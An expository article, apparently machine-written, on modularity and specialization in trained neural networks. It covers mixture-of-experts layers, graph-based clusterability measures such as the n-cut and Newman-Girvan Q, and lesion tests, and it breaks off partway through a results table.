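# Modularity and specialization in trained neural networks, including mixture-of-experts routing

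## Modules, specialization and mixture-of-experts layers

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts that work largely on their own. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines a modular system, of any kind, as one that breaks down into relatively independent subsystems that a designer can copy and recombine. Engineers build cars and software this way, partly because it makes faults easier to find, but they don't lay out the inside of an ordinary neural network like this. Training adjusts all of the network's connections together until the outputs are good, and only experiments can show whether this produces anything like a module. A module here is a set of neurons or weights that interact strongly with each other, interact weakly with the rest of the network, and together do an identifiable job.

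Most developers of large language models now use mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs, in which some layers consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of text. These models are divided into parts by design, but a part does not necessarily have a job that a person would recognize, and it may be of no use without the others.

### Neurons, weights and hidden states

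An artificial neuron multiplies each number in a list of inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, which often turns negative sums into zero or a value close to zero. The result is called the neuron's activation.

A weight is the strength of one connection between two neurons. Activity in the first neuron increases activity in the second if the weight is large and positive, decreases it if the weight is large and negative, and has little effect if the weight is near zero. Training changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the error in the network's output. Weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that people count to describe its size.

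A layer is a group of neurons that compute at the same stage. The first layer processes the input, and each later layer processes the output of earlier layers. A dense network uses every parameter to process every input.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer the model represents each token by a hidden state, a vector that typically has several thousand entries. As Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) explain in *The Expert Strikes Back*, each part of a layer computes an update and adds it to this vector rather than replacing it. The final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token, is therefore the sum of all earlier contributions.

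Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It computes the activations of a wide row of neurons from the token's hidden state, then converts them into an update vector of the same length as the hidden state. Of these two parts, MoE designs change only the feed-forward layer.

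### Why modules would help

Suppose that a network has 1,000 neurons and that any of them may affect any other. A researcher who wants to understand it has 499,500 pairs to consider. If the neurons instead form ten modules of 100, and the modules affect each other only as wholes, the researcher has 49,500 pairs of neurons within modules and 45 links between modules to consider, about a tenth of the original number. Those 45 links replace the 450,000 pairs of neurons that sit in different modules. The researcher can also study the modules one at a time, with 4,950 pairs in each.

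The argument goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures vary throughout the building at first, the cubicles within each room even out in a few hours, but the rooms take several days to reach nearly the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building.

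Simon thought most of the world was nearly decomposable, with most things only weakly connected to most other things. But he pointed out that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are. To explain why such systems are nevertheless common in nature, he described two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One has to start over whenever the phone rings, while the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces and loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. By this argument, evolution favors systems made of stable parts because they can form in the time available.

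Simon's argument may not apply to trained networks, because no one assembles them from finished pieces. All the connections are in place before training starts, and a training step can change nearly all of them slightly. His reasoning therefore explains well why modules would be useful to a researcher, but it gives a much weaker reason to expect them. Anyone looking for modules should also worry about a possibility he raised, that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape our understanding, so the world seems modular because we see only the modular part.

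### Structure, function, specialization and separability

People use "modular" for several properties, and a network can have one without the others. A network is structurally modular if the connections within groups of units are strong and the connections between groups are weak. Researchers can look for this without running the network. A network is functionally modular if it needs different groups of units for different tasks.

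Researchers usually test for functional modularity with a lesion, switching off a set of neurons or weights and observing what the network can no longer do. One lesion proves little, because some damage impairs every task and some tasks are easily disrupted. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) adopts this criterion for artificial networks.

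A network can be divided into structural modules without those modules being strongly specialized in function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network from two groups of 25 neurons, with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between them. Each group received an image of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but in principle the groups needed to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with Q, which reflects how much more often connections fall within groups than they would by chance. For two equal groups, Q cannot exceed 0.5. If one in ten of the possible links between the groups exists, Q is about 0.41, which looks very modular. Yet even at values above 0.4, the groups were only weakly specialized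 in their own digits, and specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This toy network cannot show how often the same thing happens in large ones, but it does show that function cannot be inferred directly from wiring.

Functional specialization can also exist without structural modularity. For example, two groups of neurons could be connected by strong negative weights, so that whichever group is active silences the other. If one group does addition and the other spelling, a lesion to either destroys one skill and spares the other, even though the strong connections between the groups make them look like a single module.

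Specialization is the degree to which a part responds to, or is needed for, some inputs or tasks and not others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that a system in which specialization is very pronounced might count as modular. Separability, a stronger requirement, is the degree to which a part still does its job when the rest of the network is removed.

A part of a network can be specialized for a subtask yet unable to perform it alone. In an earlier version of their study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman remarked that a subnetwork that has always received input from its neighbors, and has never been trained on its subtask alone, is unlikely to perform that subtask without some retraining. But retraining changes the subnetwork being studied. A part can also work alone without being specialized.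 If a system averages the outputs of two identical copies of a network, either copy can do the whole task without the other, so both are fully separable, but neither is specialized.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

An MoE layer replaces one large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small learned function that selects which experts process each token. The word "expert" does not imply mastery of a subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) gives the standard calculation for one token with hidden state x.

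1. The router computes one score for each expert from x.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that all are positive and they sum to 1.
3. The layer picks the k experts with the highest probabilities and runs only those on x.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its probability and adds up the results.

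Written as a formula, with E for an expert's output, p for its probability and the sum taken over the k chosen experts, the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing and add their outputs to the sum. The model then adds y to the hidden state, as it would the output of an ordinary feed-forward layer.

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the first two experts run. If the first expert's output has a 10 in some position and the second has −5 there, the layer's output in that position is 0.64 × 10 − 0.24 × 5 = 5.2. Some models apply softmax only to the k highest scores. The same two experts then run, but their weights become about 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1.

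The router selects a new set of experts for every token at every MoE layer. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts in each and runs 8 of them per token. A single token passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts, and each layer has more than a trillion possible sets of eight. The model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for a given token. These figures imply that about 29 billion parameters belong to experts and that the remaining 1.5 billion or so, in attention and elsewhere, are used for every token.

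An MoE layer has structural modularity, as defined above, by design, because experts in the same layer have no direct connections to each other. But experts are not fully isolated, because they all read from and add to the same hidden states. An expert in layer 20 works on a vector that experts in the 19 layers below it helped to produce. The design also doesn't guarantee separability. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject in a standard MoE model, its score on questions about that subject fell by around 10 percentage points. With an eighth of the experts, it fell by around 15. The experts in that model were specialized, but mostly in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. In a model that Wang and colleagues had trained so that groups of experts could work alone, the corresponding losses were about 1 and 3 points.

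### From four vowels to a trillion parameters

The mixture-of-experts idea predates large language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed using several small expert networks and a gating network, an early form of the router, that divides the cases among them. The design was meant to reduce interference, which occurs when one network learns several subtasks and weight changes that help with one tend to hurt performance on another.

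Earlier systems compared the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert had to cancel whatever error the others left, and many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's output with the correct answer separately, and the gate gave more responsibility to experts that did better than the weighted average. This makes the experts compete, and the system tends to devote one expert to each case.

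They tested it on recordings of 75 speakers saying four vowels that form two easily confused pairs, roughly those of "heed" and "hid" and of "had" and "hod". Different experts came to specialize in different pairs, although the training data didn't identify the pairs. Mixtures of experts and ordinary networks of similar size both reached 90 percent accuracy on new speakers, but the mixtures needed only about half as many passes through the training data. The gate ended up using only two or three of the experts.

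The 1991 system ran every expert on every case and used the gate only to weight the results, so it saved no computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) ran only the top k experts for each input, so a model could gain parameters with little extra computation. In one series of language models, four experts were active at a time while the total ranged from 4 to 4,096. Computation stayed roughly constant, and the largest model had 24 percent lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word. Their biggest MoE layers had up to 137 billion parameters. They found that the gate tends to choose the same few experts, which then train faster and are chosen even more often. To counter this, they added penalties for uneven use, which were forerunners of today's load-balancing loss.

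These were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Li (2026) traces the later history in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. GShard brought MoE layers into transformers with more than 600 billion parameters and used two experts per token. Switch Transformer reduced this to one. Mixtral, with eight large experts per layer, showed that the approach worked in an openly released model. DeepSeekMoE then split the experts into many smaller ones and added shared experts, in the hope that common knowledge would collect in the shared experts and leave the others free to specialize. Li notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger relative of the Qwen model above, has fine-grained experts but no shared one.

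In 2026, Herbst and colleagues called MoE the dominant choice for scaling language models. The table gives the dimensions of five models from 2025. Four are from a list in *MoRE* (2026), a paper on router design, and the last is from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*.

| Model | Experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 128 | 1 | 400 billion | 17 billion |
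| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 512 | 10 | 80 billion | 3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

Researchers adopted mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers mainly to reduce the computation that large models need. A smaller line of research, which Herbst and colleagues review, uses MoE-style designs to make models easier to understand. Researchers still disagree about whether the experts in standard MoE models divide text by subject, by word or by something narrower.

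### When a neuron is the wrong unit

So far, "module" has meant a set of neurons. This definition works well if each neuron has one role, but many do not. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, for example legal citations, the color green and the end of a list. A researcher cannot tell from its activation alone which of them is present, and lesioning the neuron may impair the network's processing of all three.

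Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to many concepts. A network can represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and keeping the directions nearly at right angles. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few of the concepts occur together, but each neuron then helps represent many of them.

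A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate what is mixed together in a hidden state. It rewrites the state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing. Herbst and colleagues point out that the method takes a lot of compute because every layer to be interpreted needs its own training run.

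Polysemantic neurons do not rule out modules. Saha and colleagues argue that two computations can each use every neuron and still be independent if they occupy different directions in the space that the neurons span. They trained small networks on eleven tasks from cognitive science and picked two that have no computation in common. In networks with one type of neuron, lesions to sets of neurons produced no double dissociation, with a score of 0.00. When they searched for directions and removed those instead, the score rose to 0.37 with directions at right angles and to 0.47 without that restriction. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, lists features but does not show whether one computation would survive the loss of another. The search is limited, however, because the researcher has to name the two tasks in advance and can find only the division that those tasks define.

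Experts may be the wrong units to divide an MoE model into, for a similar reason. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the experts of six MoE models for the neurons that contribute most on text from a given domain, such as medicine or computer code. The sets of neurons differed clearly between domains, but each set was spread over many experts, and those experts also held neurons that mattered for other domains.

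## Measuring clusters in a network's weights

To look for structural modules, researchers turn a network's weights into a graph, divide the graph into groups and measure how much connection weight crosses between groups. The main measurements date from 2020 and 2021 and come from image classifiers, most of them tiny by today's standards.

### From a network to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a weight. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. They joined neurons in adjacent layers with an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so connections of −3 and 3 get the same edge weight. The edges have no direction, and the graph omits biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's weighted sum of inputs.

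Convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, need a different rule. They slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where some pattern occurs. The nodes are these channels, and the connection between two of them is a small grid of numbers. The edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values of those numbers.

### The normalized cut

The normalized cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the graph into k groups. A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its members' degrees. For each group, divide the weight of the edges that leave it by its volume, then add up the results:

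n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the i-th group and W is the edge weight between that group and the rest of the network. A low n-cut means that the network is clusterable.

Suppose a network has two input neurons, a and b, and two output neurons, c and d. The edges a–c and b–d have weight 3, and the edges a–d and b–c have weight 1. Every neuron has degree 4, so the groups {a, c} and {b, d} each have volume 8. The two weak edges between the groups have a total weight of 2. The n-cut divides that weight by each group's volume and adds the results, which gives 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Splitting off neuron a gives a higher, and so worse, n-cut of 4/4 + 4/12 = 1.33. Dividing by volume penalizes splitting off single neurons because they have little volume.

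The n-cut divided by k is the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of its group. To choose the edge, we pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons, with heavier edges proportionally more likely. This probability is 0.25 in the paired network. It cannot exceed 1, so the n-cut cannot exceed k. Assigning neurons to k equal groups at random would keep about one edge in k inside a group, so the n-cut would be about k − 1.

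### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for all but the smallest networks. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one.

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A, with one row and one column for each neuron.
2. Build the degree matrix D, which has the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
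3. Compute the Laplacian, L = D − A, and from it the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector gives each neuron a number, such that multiplying by the matrix only rescales the whole list. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
5. Each neuron now has k numbers, one from each eigenvector. Treat them as the coordinates of a point and group the points with k-means. This algorithm places k centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes.

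The procedure works because the normalized Laplacian takes each neuron's number and subtracts the weighted average of its neighbors' numbers. If the eigenvalue is small, that difference is small, so strongly connected neurons have similar numbers and end up close together.

In the paired network, the two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.5. With the neurons in the order a, b, c, d, their eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). In the second eigenvector, neuron a has the value 1, and the weighted average of its neighbors is (3 × 1 + 1 × −1)/4 = 0.5. Neuron a's value minus this average is 0.5, which equals the eigenvalue times a's value, as required. Each neuron's values in the two eigenvectors are its coordinates, so a and c are both at (1, 1) and b and d are both at (1, −1), and k-means returns the groups {a, c} and {b, d}.

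### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

If the same four weights are rearranged so that a–c and a–d have weight 3 while b–c and b–d have weight 1, neuron a has strong connections to both outputs. The groups {a, c} and {b, d} have volumes of 10 and 6, and the edges between them have a total weight of 4, so the n-cut is 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07. No other division into two groups has a lower n-cut.

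The paired and lopsided networks contain the same weights, so the difference between 0.5 and 1.07 comes entirely from how the weights are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguished absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, from relative clusterability, which compares the n-cut with those of networks made by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. The comparison is necessary because some sets of weights are easy to cut in almost any arrangement. If nine weights in ten are zero, for example, the graph has many gaps wherever the remaining weights fall.

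There are six ways to arrange two 3s and two 1s in the four-neuron network. Two of them give an n-cut of 0.5 and four give 1.07, so a third of all shuffles would match the paired network, and its low score could easily be due to chance. A network with thousands of connections has far more arrangements, and their n-cuts usually vary little. If a trained network's weights were arranged at random, it would have a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles only about 2 percent of the time.

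Shuffling within layers also controls for the effect of depth. Suppose a network has four equally wide layers and all its weights are equal. Putting the first two layers in one group and the last two in another cuts only one of the three sets of connections. This gives an n-cut of 0.67, although the weights have no structure. Every shuffled network can be split the same way with the same n-cut, so clusterability that comes only from depth does not count as relative clusterability.

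### Newman and Girvan's modularity

The measure Q, which Béna and Goodman used in their experiments with two groups of neurons, comes from the network scientists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. It is the share of edge weight that lies inside groups, minus the share that would lie there by chance:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m)

Here m is the total edge weight, dᵢ is the degree of neuron i, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of neurons in the same group. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the weight that neurons i and j would share if connections depended only on their degrees. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) point out in *Clustering units in neural networks* that without this term, the best solution would always be to put every neuron in one group.

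In the paired network, 6 of the 8 units of edge weight lie inside the groups {a, c} and {b, d}, a share of 0.75. Each group has half of the total volume, so the expected share is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Q is 0.25. In the lopsided network, no division has a Q above 0, which is the Q of a single group containing all four neurons. With Q, unlike the n-cut, the researcher does not have to choose the number of groups in advance.

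Q can overstate modularity in layered networks because its model of chance allows any two neurons to connect, while real connections run only between adjacent layers. The four-layer network with equal weights gets a Q of 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17, just from grouping neighboring layers. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a study of networks trained by reinforcement learning, found a related problem in the Louvain algorithm, a fast and popular way to search for a high Q, which produced groups that spanned too few layers. A search can also find a positive Q in a random graph, so Q, like the n-cut, needs to be compared with its value for shuffled weights.

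### Digits and clothing

For their main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks to classify either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, with about 1,800 neurons and 400,000 weights in total. The researchers trained five networks in each condition, divided each into 12 groups and compared it with 50 shuffles. Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4 out of a possible 12, so on average about 86 percent of a group's connection weight led out of it.

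They varied pruning and dropout in particular. Pruning gradually removes weights in a final phase of training, here until 90 percent were gone. The researchers included it because pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biological systems. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, here half of them, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one. The table gives the averages for digits.

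| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |

The results for clothing were similar, with a lowest average of 8.11. Training without pruning barely lowered the n-cut, although the small difference from the shuffles was consistent. Pruning lowered it much more, by 1.4 from about 10.3, but the n-cut of the shuffled pruned networks was also 1.1 lower, so most of the drop did not depend on where the surviving weights were. When the researchers combined pruning with dropout, the learned arrangement of the weights accounted for nearly half of the drop.

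A further test shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning and left the pruned weights at zero. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these shuffled networks, which had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones. Both the pattern of surviving connections and their strengths therefore contributed to the trained networks' low n-cuts.

These networks are clusterable only in relative terms. An n-cut of 8.35 out of 12 means that about 70 percent of a typical group's connection weight leads out of it, so a person studying one group could not ignore the others. This is well short of what Simon meant by near-decomposability. The first version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The researchers also lesioned some of the groups, because these scores don't show whether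 a group has a function.

Dropout unexpectedly made networks easier to divide into clusters. It encourages a neuron to draw on many others in case some are missing, which should make a network harder to divide. The researchers left the reason as an open question, but the effect also appears with a measure other than the n-cut. Lange and colleagues computed Q from how similarly pairs of neurons behaved, without clustering the weights, and found that dropout greatly increased it in their small networks too.

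With 4, 7 or 10 groups, most of the pruned networks were again more clusterable than their shuffles, this time in a comparison with 320 shuffles. With two groups, however, none of the 40 networks passed the test, probably because the best two-way cut separates early layers from late ones, and shuffling within layers leaves that cut almost unchanged.

### Photographs

The pattern was less regular in harder image tasks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also reports results for fully connected networks trained on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network was pruned, divided into four groups and compared with 320 shuffles. Of the 10 networks trained without dropout, only 1 had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and 5 had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. Of the 10 trained with dropout, 9 had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.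 The networks classified poorly, with accuracy of about 42 percent, so they may not have learned enough to develop any structure.

Results for more accurate classifiers were mixed. In 2021 Filan and colleagues trained VGG networks, a deep convolutional design, to between 86 and 91 percent accuracy on the same photographs. With pruning and dropout, the average n-cut was 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffles, and all five networks passed. With pruning but no dropout, the trained networks averaged 8.13 and their shuffles only 3.60, so training had produced an arrangement much harder to divide than a random one. Of 25 VGG networks trained without pruning, one passed. Of 40 smaller convolutional networks trained on digits and clothing, none passed after pruning.

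A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, objected that the strongest results depended on pruning, which is not common practice, and suspected that pruning might increase clusterability almost by definition. The second concern is overstated, because some very sparse graphs, called expanders, are hard to divide, and the pruned networks with fully connected layers were usually easier to divide than shuffled versions with equally few connections. The first objection stands, and it limits how far results from the small networks apply to networks that people actually use.

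The researchers examined six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They did not prune these networks for the study, and they compared each one with 100 shuffled versions of it.

| Network | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
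| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Five of the networks had lower n-cuts than all 100 shuffles, and Inception-V3 had a lower one than 99 of them. This is the best evidence that relative clusterability occurs in ordinary large image models, but the effect is small. ResNet-50 looks far more clusterable than VGG-16, but its shuffles do too, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the architecture. The researchers gave the same explanation for Inception-V3, which was designed with parallel branches. Rohin Shah, who edits the newsletter, singled out the ResNet-50 figure as hard to interpret, partly because the clustering algorithm was less stable on these large networks. The study also had only one trained copy of each network.

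### Tasks with separable parts

Filan and colleagues suspected that a network becomes clusterable when its parts compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version of the task, the digits were different and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. In the control version, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it.

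After pruning, networks trained on sums had an average n-cut of 8.46, which was 0.72 below their shuffles. Networks trained on matching digits averaged 8.92, only 0.11 below theirs. This fits the hypothesis. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing, numbering the classes so they could be added, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35. The networks trained on sums were also slightly less clusterable, with an average n-cut of 8.64 against 8.45.

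Another task gave clearer support. Networks received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials, each a sum of terms from the same set of nine, such as x²y. Computing the terms separately and then combining them would be efficient. The pruned networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled versions.

But training on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, in which some images showed digits and others showed vertical lines to be counted, did not produce the most easily divided networks. Without dropout, the average n-cut was 7.96 for the mixture, 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. If different regions of a network specialized in different kinds of input, the mixture should have had the lowest n-cut. The lines dataset is artificial, so this is weak evidence against such specialization, but it gives some reason to doubt that a network has a module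 for each subject in its training data.

The researchers also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels. Their n-cuts before pruning stayed in the range for untrained networks, and after pruning they matched those of the networks' shuffled versions, at about 9.3. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. Adjusting weights is evidently not enough to make a network clusterable.

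With only 3,000 noise images and no dropout, all ten networks memorized the labels and became clusterable. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles. Training on digits had given almost the same figures, 8.88 and 9.18. So clusterability comes with learning, as the researchers concluded, even when the labels are meaningless. Random labels contain no subtasks that a person would recognize, so a low n-cut alone is no reason to expect the groups to correspond to understandable steps.

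### Information missing from the graph

Taking absolute values discards the difference between excitatory and inhibitory connections. It can also exaggerate the connection between two groups of neurons, because the graph counts a positive route and a negative route as strong links even when their effects cancel. Because the graph is built from weights alone, a heavy edge may come from a neuron that is almost never active on real inputs.

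The n-cut can also be low when most of the network isn't modular. If eleven pairs of neurons are disconnected from the rest of a network, with the neurons in each pair connected only to each other, then dividing the network into those pairs and one large remainder gives an n-cut of zero, however interconnected the remainder is. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero this way when they trained with a penalty on large weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, which was reasonable but shows how much the score depends on the grouping being balanced.

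Measuring clusters is also difficult because different weights can describe the same computation. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the network's output, but it makes the neuron's ties to the previous layer much stronger in the graph. When the researchers trained networks to be more clusterable, they normalized the weights to remove this freedom to rescale.

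Rescaling still treats each neuron as a separate unit, and neurons may be the wrong units. Each node can belong to only one group, so clustering has to place a polysemantic neuron according to just one of its roles. The graph also cannot show computations that separate by direction but not by neuron, as in Saha and colleagues' experiments.

### From image classifiers to language models

The problem of units is worse in a transformer. Its layers communicate through a vector called the hidden state, or residual stream, and the individual entries of this vector have no special status. With minor adjustments to the normalization steps, an engineer could rotate the vector's coordinate system and change every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. This would change the weights, and any n-cut computed from them, but not the model's outputs.

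The right choice of edges is also not obvious. No weight directly connects a part of layer 3 to a part of layer 7, but one can affect the other through the hidden state. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated these indirect links to build a graph of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. They multiplied the matrix an earlier head uses to write to the hidden state by the matrix a later head uses to read from it. The size of the product, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how strongly the two heads could interact. Rotating the hidden state's coordinates does not change this measure, because the rotation cancels in the product.

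They calculated such links for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads in this graph. But they left out the feed-forward layers, and they looked for groups using correlations in the heads' activity instead of the weights. The weights predicted that activity poorly. Across all pairs of heads, the correlation between the strength of a link and how much the two heads' activity varied together was about zero in GPT-2 and Pythia and 0.08 in Llama. It was higher in some parts of the models, up to 0.40 in Pythia's early layers.

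Other studies have applied parts of the older method to language models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a Q of 0.283 for a graph of GPT-2's attention heads. Positive modularity also appeared during training in the weights of BDH-GPU, which *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduced as an alternative to the transformer. Recent work such as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead evaluates groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by whether the model's behavior depends on them.

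The closest thing to a repetition is *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who avoided the problem of the hidden state by taking one weight matrix at a time. They adapted the spectral method to divide a layer's inputs and outputs into k matching clusters, then measured the share of the squared weights inside the clusters. Squaring gives strong connections more influence, so the paired network would score 18/20, or 0.9, although only 75 percent of its edge weight is inside the groups.

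For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for randomly chosen clusters. More clusters gave lower scores. The researchers reported similar results for Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and described the clusters as highly enmeshed. Even the small margin over 0.5 may overstate the structure, because an algorithm that searches for good clusters can beat randomly chosen ones in a matrix of random numbers. Comparing the score with those of shuffled matrices would correct for this. None of these language-model studies runs the full 2021 test, which compares the n-cut of a graph of all the model's weights with those of shuffled copies.

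## Testing whether parts of a network do separate jobs

A group of neurons with strong internal connections doesn't necessarily do a separate job, since even the networks that memorized random labels became clusterable. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests one reason why structural modules may not be functional ones. Signals cross a network in many steps, so structural modules become functional only if the signals' paths don't cross the boundaries between them.

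Researchers have to run the network to learn what a group of neurons does. They have damaged groups to see what fails, searched for the smallest set of weights that can do a task, and sorted neurons by how they behave.

### Lesions compared with random groups

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) starts from an ideal case in which each subtask is necessary for good performance, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing a group should then seriously harm the network's performance, a property the paper calls importance. The neurons in a group should also respond to related features of the input, which the paper calls coherence. A computer can measure both without a person working out what the group does.

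One study used spectral clustering to divide the neurons of image classifiers into 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, then split each cluster by layer. It built the graph of neurons from either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activity, and clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, which gave four ways of dividing each network.

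To measure the importance of a group of neurons, the researchers set all the weights into and out of the group to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell. They also used this test to measure coherence, by taking the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across classes. If a group only recognizes cats, removing it should reduce accuracy on cats much more than on trucks. Another measure of coherence used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates the group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate a whole group, the group's neurons probably respond to related features. The researchers also checked whether the network confidently assigned that image to a single class.

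Almost any lesion does some damage, and the amount depends on the group's size and layer. Hod and colleagues therefore compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They combined a network's results into the Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

n is the number of groups, and pᵢ is group i's position among the 20 on a scale from 0 (most important or coherent) to 1 (least). A group ranked first has a p of 0.025 and contributes 3.69 to the sum, while a group ranked last has a p of 0.975 and contributes 0.03. If the clusters were no different from random groups, F would average 0.98.

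The table gives results for groups found by clustering the weights of the whole network. The average damage is on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means a group does as much damage as an average random group. The other columns give Fisher statistics.

| Network and images | Damage from lesions | Average damage | Uneven damage across classes | Response to one image |
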